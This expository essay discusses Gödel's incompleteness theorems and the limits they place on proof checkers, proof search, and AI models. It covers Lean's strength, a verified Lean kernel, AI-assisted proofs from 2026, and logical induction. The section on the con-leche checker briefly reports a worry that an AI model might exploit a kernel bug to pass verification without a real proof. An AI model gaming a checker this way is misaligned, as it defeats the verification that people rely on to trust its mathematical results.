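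A more natural idealisation gives a real person unlimited time and memory but leaves their way of thinking unchanged. Whether a machine could match this person is a real question, because it depends on whether their thinking follows a program. But it may not have a definite answer. Over a billion years, the axioms someone came to accept could depend on which problems they worked on and whom they talked to. There might then be no single set of statements that the person "could prove" and that a machine would have to match.

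Feferman quotes a related doubt from the logician George Boolos's introduction to the published Gibbs lecture. Boolos wrote that it is "certainly not obvious" what it means to call the human mind a finite machine, and that saying a machine *represents* the mind leaves open how it does so. Koellner is also sceptical of the terms of the debate. He compares joining it to entering Kafka's castle, where everything proceeds rationally once one accepts an implausible scenario.

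This vagueness helps explain why the formal systems do not settle the question. The principles of EAT hold if the mathematician knows every arithmetical truth, in which case no machine can match her. Reinhardt's result shows that they are also compatible with a mathematician whose theorems a machine can list. Deciding between these cases would require a much fuller account of what the ideal mathematician can do, which Gödel's theorems do not provide.

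## What does incompleteness forbid a theorem-proving machine to do?

Real theorem-proving machines run definite programs, so we can state the limits Gödel's theorems place on them more exactly than we can for an ideal mathematician, who is hard to define. These limits depend on how the machine works. A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks proofs that people or other programs have written. A proof search program looks for proofs in a fixed formal system. A trained AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude, guesses at proofs, makes mistakes, corrects some of them and can propose new axioms.

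### Checking and searching

Incompleteness limits which statements have proofs, not whether a machine can check them. By definition, a machine can tell whether a given text is a proof in a formal system F, so a correctly written proof assistant with enough time and memory gets every case right. But if F is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, no person or machine can write a proof of Con(F) that a checker for F will accept. Even someone with the powers Lucas claimed, who could recognize every true Gödel sentence as true, would have to add an axiom before the checker accepted a proof of F's Gödel sentence.

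A program that goes through all possible proofs in F eventually finds a proof of every theorem of F. If it looks for a proof and a refutation at the same time, it settles every statement that F settles and runs forever on the rest. The theorems also rule out a program that reliably identifies these undecided statements in advance. With such a program, one could decide whether any statement is a theorem of F by running it first and starting the search only if F settles the statement. But no consistent system with enough arithmetic is decidable. For the same reason, no program can compute from a statement how long to search before giving up.

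In practice, blind search fails long before incompleteness matters. The shorter of two Lean proofs of the Riemann hypothesis has about 76,000 lines. If a line averages 40 characters, chosen from a set of 100, the number of possible files of that length has about six million digits. A cleverer search can find proofs much sooner but does not change which statements have proofs.

### Guessing and revising

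A trained AI model is not tied to one set of axioms. If it cannot prove a statement in PA, it can try ZFC, or suggest a large cardinal axiom. So the model might still settle a statement that is undecidable in ZFC. Gödel's theorems limit the model only when applied to the set of all statements it would ever accept.

Suppose the model runs forever on a fixed program, with unlimited memory and no outside input, and never withdraws a statement it has accepted. Another machine could run the same program and list all the arithmetical statements the model accepts. Let E be the formal system whose axioms are these statements. If E is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, it leaves some arithmetical statement undecided and does not prove Con(E), so the model never accepts Con(E). The model cannot avoid this limit by proposing new axioms, because E already includes every axiom it will ever propose.

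The model can still accept that PA, ZFC and Lean are consistent, as any mathematician can. But it cannot accept Con(E), a single arithmetical statement about the whole of its own future output. People might fail to accept the corresponding statement about themselves because they do not know their own program. An AI model could use a copy of its program to write Con(E) down, but if it then accepted Con(E), E would be inconsistent.

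If E is inconsistent, Gödel's theorems do not limit it. This case is realistic, because AI models choose their words partly at random and may give opposite answers to the same question at different times. But an inconsistent E proves every statement, so escaping the theorems this way is useless. Random choices do not help a consistent machine either. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare showed in 1972 that a program choosing at random has zero probability of producing a complete and consistent set of statements that includes the axioms of PA.

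A model that withdraws its mistakes is different, as Turing's remarks on fallible machines suggest. The statements that it accepts and never withdraws may not be the theorems of any formal system. A simple program can even reach the right verdict on every universal arithmetical statement, by accepting each one until it finds a counterexample. Even so, revision has limits:

- The program cannot always announce when it has reached its final verdict. If it could, it would solve the halting problem.
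- No program can reach the right verdict in this way on every statement of the form "for every n there is an m that passes a certain mechanical test together with n". The conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 has this form. A program that changes its verdict finitely often can do only as much as a computer that looks up answers to the halting problem, and such a computer has a halting problem of its own, which it cannot solve.

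People often use an AI model together with a proof assistant such as Lean, which rejects bad proofs, so the model's mistakes do little harm. But anyone who accepts only what Lean has checked is bound by Lean's limits, however inventive the model is.

### How strong is Lean?

Lean uses *type theory* instead of set theory. Every object has a type. For example, the number 3 has the type of natural numbers. A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, so Lean checks a proof by checking its type. Types belong to larger types called *universes*, which form an endless series. Lean also has three standard axioms. One makes equivalent statements equal, one is a form of the axiom of choice, and one allows objects to be grouped and the members of a group to be treated as equal.

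Universes do roughly the same job as inaccessible cardinals, which are very large infinite sizes that ZFC cannot prove to exist. Let ZFCₙ be ZFC with the axiom that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals, and let ZFC\* combine ZFC₁, ZFC₂, ZFC₃ and so on. Mario Carneiro proved in his 2019 master's thesis that Lean and ZFC\* are *equiconsistent*, which means that if either system is consistent, so is the other (Zulip Chat Archive, 2021). He warns in *Lean4Lean* that his proof does not directly cover the current version, Lean 4, which has some additional features.

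Equiconsistent systems can prove different things. If ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC + not-Con(ZFC), but the second system proves the false statement that ZFC is inconsistent. Bresolin and Mamino therefore needed a separate argument to show that Lean and the strengthened set theory agree about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. They describe the added assumption as "there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals". This has to mean the infinite list of axioms in ZFC\*, because a single axiom saying there are infinitely many would prove Lean consistent, which Lean itself cannot do.

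Lean is stronger than ZFC. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, found that Lean needs only two universes and the law of excluded middle (every statement either holds or fails) to prove that ZF is consistent. The consistency of ZFC follows, because Gödel proved that ZFC is consistent if ZF is. Lean can therefore prove that a machine searching for a contradiction in ZF never stops, which ZFC cannot prove. It can also prove Goodstein's theorem, which PA cannot prove. But Lean does not settle the continuum hypothesis, as Carneiro notes in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024).

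For each particular n, Lean can prove that ZFCₙ is consistent, using a model of set theory that Benjamin Werner built in 1997. Larger values of n require more universes, and any one proof uses only finitely many. If Lean is consistent, it cannot prove in a single theorem that ZFCₙ is consistent for *every* n:

1. Suppose Lean proved this. A contradiction in ZFC\* would use only finitely many axioms, so it would already be a contradiction in some ZFCₙ. Lean would therefore prove that ZFC\* is consistent.
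2. Carneiro's proof gives a way of turning any contradiction in Lean into a contradiction in ZFC\*. Lean can verify this, so it would prove its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's second theorem, Lean would then be inconsistent.

PA_ω has the same limit, since it proves each earlier stage consistent but not itself.

### Adding the missing assumption

A Lean user can get past this limit by declaring a new axiom, which takes one line of code. Lean checks only that the axiom is properly formed. If the user adds the axiom that ZFCₙ is consistent for every n, they can carry out steps 1 and 2 in Lean and prove that the original system is consistent. The enlarged system still does not prove *its* own consistency, unless it is inconsistent. The user could also prove, without adding an axiom, that *if* the set theory is consistent, then so is Lean.

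In 2026 Joachim Breitner, a computer scientist who works on Lean, obtained a theorem of this conditional kind. He supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a checker for Lean proofs that is itself written in Lean, together with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. The proof follows Carneiro in modeling each type as a set and each object of that type as a member of the set. A false statement corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so it can have no proof. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Lean's official checker accepted Breitner and Claude's proof, and that the proof assumes that the set theory used in the model is consistent. If Lean is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem neither Breitner nor Claude could have removed every such assumption.

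An inconsistent Lean would accept the same theorem, so this may look circular, but Breitner mainly wanted to rule out programming errors. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. The official checker accepted the disproof because it failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "False", from which anything follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report. A week-old version of an independent checker, nanoda, had also accepted Kumar's file because of an unrelated error.

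Lean's rules did not allow this proof, so the bug does not show that the rules are inconsistent. But the program people were running did not follow those rules exactly, and in effect it could prove anything. Gödel's second theorem concerns the rules and gives no reason to expect such bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding them, which made a verified checker urgent. Some people also worried that an AI model might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, but Breitner had not seen one do this without being asked.

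### What machines proved in 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, states the hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that several independent checkers, including Con-leche, accept the proof.

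Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). So Alpöge and Claude did not need to go beyond Lean's usual system. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports checks of the same proof and of the 76,000-line version, which Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic produced with Claude five days later. Both versions also prove a more general hypothesis about a family of functions related to the one Riemann studied.

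To accept a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one only has to believe that Lean is consistent, not that universes or inaccessible cardinals exist. The hypothesis is equivalent to a universal arithmetical statement, so if it were false, Lean could also refute it and would therefore be inconsistent.

For some other kinds of theorem, such as VP ≠ VNP, one has to trust Lean a little more. This conjecture from the late 1970s is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the main open problem in the theory of computation. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Both are sums of products, with one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and each column. The *permanent* adds all the products, while the *determinant* subtracts half of them. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant. VP ≠ VNP is the statement that the number of additions and multiplications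 needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

Even if Lean is consistent, a Lean proof of VP ≠ VNP would not guarantee that it is true, because VP ≠ VNP is not a universal arithmetical statement. It is the claim that for every polynomial limit on the number of steps, there is a table size for which that many steps are not enough. Tarski's procedure for the real numbers can check whether a given number of steps is enough for a given size, so the claim has the form "for every number there is another that passes a mechanical test", like the Paris–Harrington statement. Inferring its truth from a Lean proof requires Lean to be 1-consistent, which means that Lean never proves falsely that some number passes a mechanical test. This assumption is slightly stronger than consistency, but most people who trust Lean believe it too.

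The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was one of many new results. In October alone, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI put the total computing cost of finding new results on ten open problems at roughly $2,000, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

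The models still made mistakes, and OpenAI later retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error. According to the blog post, Lean code written by AI also needs testing, since it may correctly prove the wrong statement.

### What the results refute

The results of 2026 show that machines can do deep mathematics while following fixed rules, which some readers of Gödel had thought impossible. Claude runs on ordinary computers, which follow a fixed program even when that program includes random choices. The proof it helped to find also follows the fixed rules of Lean. Nagel and Newman thought that the brain's rules were far more powerful than a machine's, but they compared the brain only with the machines conceived by 1958, so their claim may have been true when they made it.

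Human guidance may have been essential for the Riemann Hypothesis, the hardest problem, but not for deep mathematics in general. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that the proof took months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance, so one might object that Alpöge did the part that fixed rules could not. But according to the same report, most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

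The results do not refute Lucas or Penrose, whose arguments concern what is possible in principle. For any finite list of theorems, there is a program that prints their proofs, so no list of successes could show that a machine can match everything a mind could ever do. Putnam and others found flaws in Lucas's argument, but those flaws do not depend on what computers have proved.

Penrose loses some indirect support for his view that mathematical understanding depends on an uncomputable process in the brain. If finding deep proofs required such a process, computers could not find them. Penrose can still say that computers find proofs without understanding them, or that they rely on the work of people who did understand. But it is now harder to argue that we need uncomputable physics to explain how mathematicians make discoveries.

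Gödel's theorems also still apply to the new machines. The Riemann hypothesis turned out to be provable in Lean, so incompleteness did not prevent a machine from finding a proof there. To settle a statement that Lean can neither prove nor disprove, an AI model would have to propose a new axiom and give people a reason to accept it, and such a reason is harder to check than a proof.

### Confidence without proof

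An AI model that proposes Con(F) as a new axiom needs a reason to believe it other than a proof in F. One possible reason is inductive evidence, such as the fact that no contradiction in F has been found so far. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) showed how a machine could use such evidence systematically.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm gives every arithmetical statement a probability and revises these probabilities each day, while another program lists the theorems of PA. Each statement is like a share that pays $1 if true and nothing if false, and its probability is the price at which anyone can buy or sell the share. The algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that a reasonably fast program can carry out makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. Garrabrant and colleagues build such an algorithm by simulating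 more and more strategies and setting prices at which those strategies cannot keep making money.

Let Cₙ be the statement that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than 10ⁿ symbols. PA is consistent, so it can prove each Cₙ by checking every string below that length, though this soon takes longer than the age of the universe. Suppose the price of Cₙ on day n was below 95 cents for infinitely many n. A trader could buy a share of Cₙ on such a day, wait until Cₙ appeared on the list of theorems and the share was worth $1, and repeat. Each round would earn at least 5 cents, and the trader would never risk more than a dollar. Since a logical inductor does not allow this, the price of Cₙ on day n must approach $1.

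The inductor therefore comes to assign a probability close to 1 to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction below a given length, long before anyone could check every proof of that length. The result still holds if 10ⁿ is replaced by any faster-growing function that a computer can calculate. It also holds for ZFC or any other consistent formal system, even if the list contains only theorems of PA, because one can prove in PA whether a given string is a proof of a contradiction in those systems.

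The full statement Con(PA) is different, because PA neither proves nor refutes it. If its price fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would spend less than a dollar in total for an unlimited number of shares, each of which might still pay $1. The price therefore stays above some positive amount. The same argument about the negation of Con(PA) keeps the price from approaching $1. So the inductor never becomes certain of Con(PA), and the theorems do not determine how confident it becomes.

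Gödel's second theorem does not prevent any of this, because giving a statement a high probability is not proving it. An inductor can also trust its own future judgement in a way that a formal system cannot. Löb proved in 1955 that a formal system F with enough arithmetic proves "if F proves A, then A" only when it already proves A. Gödel's second theorem is the special case where A is 0 = 1. But Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues write in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, the inductor already gives it a probability of at least 90%.

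Chalmers had shown that complete certainty of one's own consistency leads to a contradiction. The inductor avoids this by never assigning complete certainty to claims about its exact prices. Take the sentence "Today's price for this sentence is below 80 cents." If the inductor could determine the price exactly, it could also determine whether the sentence was true, and the price would be wrong. Instead, the price of each day's version of the sentence approaches 80 cents over time. The inductor can determine that the price is very close to 80 cents, but not reliably whether it is above or below.

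A machine can therefore have good reason to be confident in a system without proving it consistent, but it doesn't follow that present AI models reason this way. The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to use, and nobody has shown that a model like Claude satisfies the conditions for a logical inductor.

### How mathematicians trust ZFC

Mathematicians also believe that ZFC is consistent without having proved it from weaker assumptions. Part of their evidence is that people have used its axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction. This resembles the inductor's evidence and best supports a similar conclusion, that nobody will find a contradiction short enough for people to write down.

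Many mathematicians have a further reason, a picture of what the axioms of ZFC describe. They imagine building sets in stages, each collecting sets from earlier ones, and the axioms seem true of the result. The inductor's guarantee does not depend on any such picture. The inductor becomes just as confident that PA + not-Con(PA) has no short contradictions, since that system is consistent too. A mathematician would agree that the system is consistent but reject it because its axiom not-Con(PA) is false.

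So a mathematician can have reasons to accept axioms beyond the failure to find a contradiction. But these reasons are not proofs, and they have misled people before. Reinhardt proposed a large cardinal axiom that Kunen later refuted. No one has shown that a machine could not use the same reasons. An AI model can learn from mathematicians' writing the picture of sets as built in stages and use it to argue for an axiom, whether or not it understands the picture as they do.

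Mathematicians rely on such unproved confidence even for their best-checked results. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they had "full confidence" in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and noted that the correctness proof for con-leche is relative to set theory. A more powerful computer could repeat all their checks, but it would also have to start from some such assumption.
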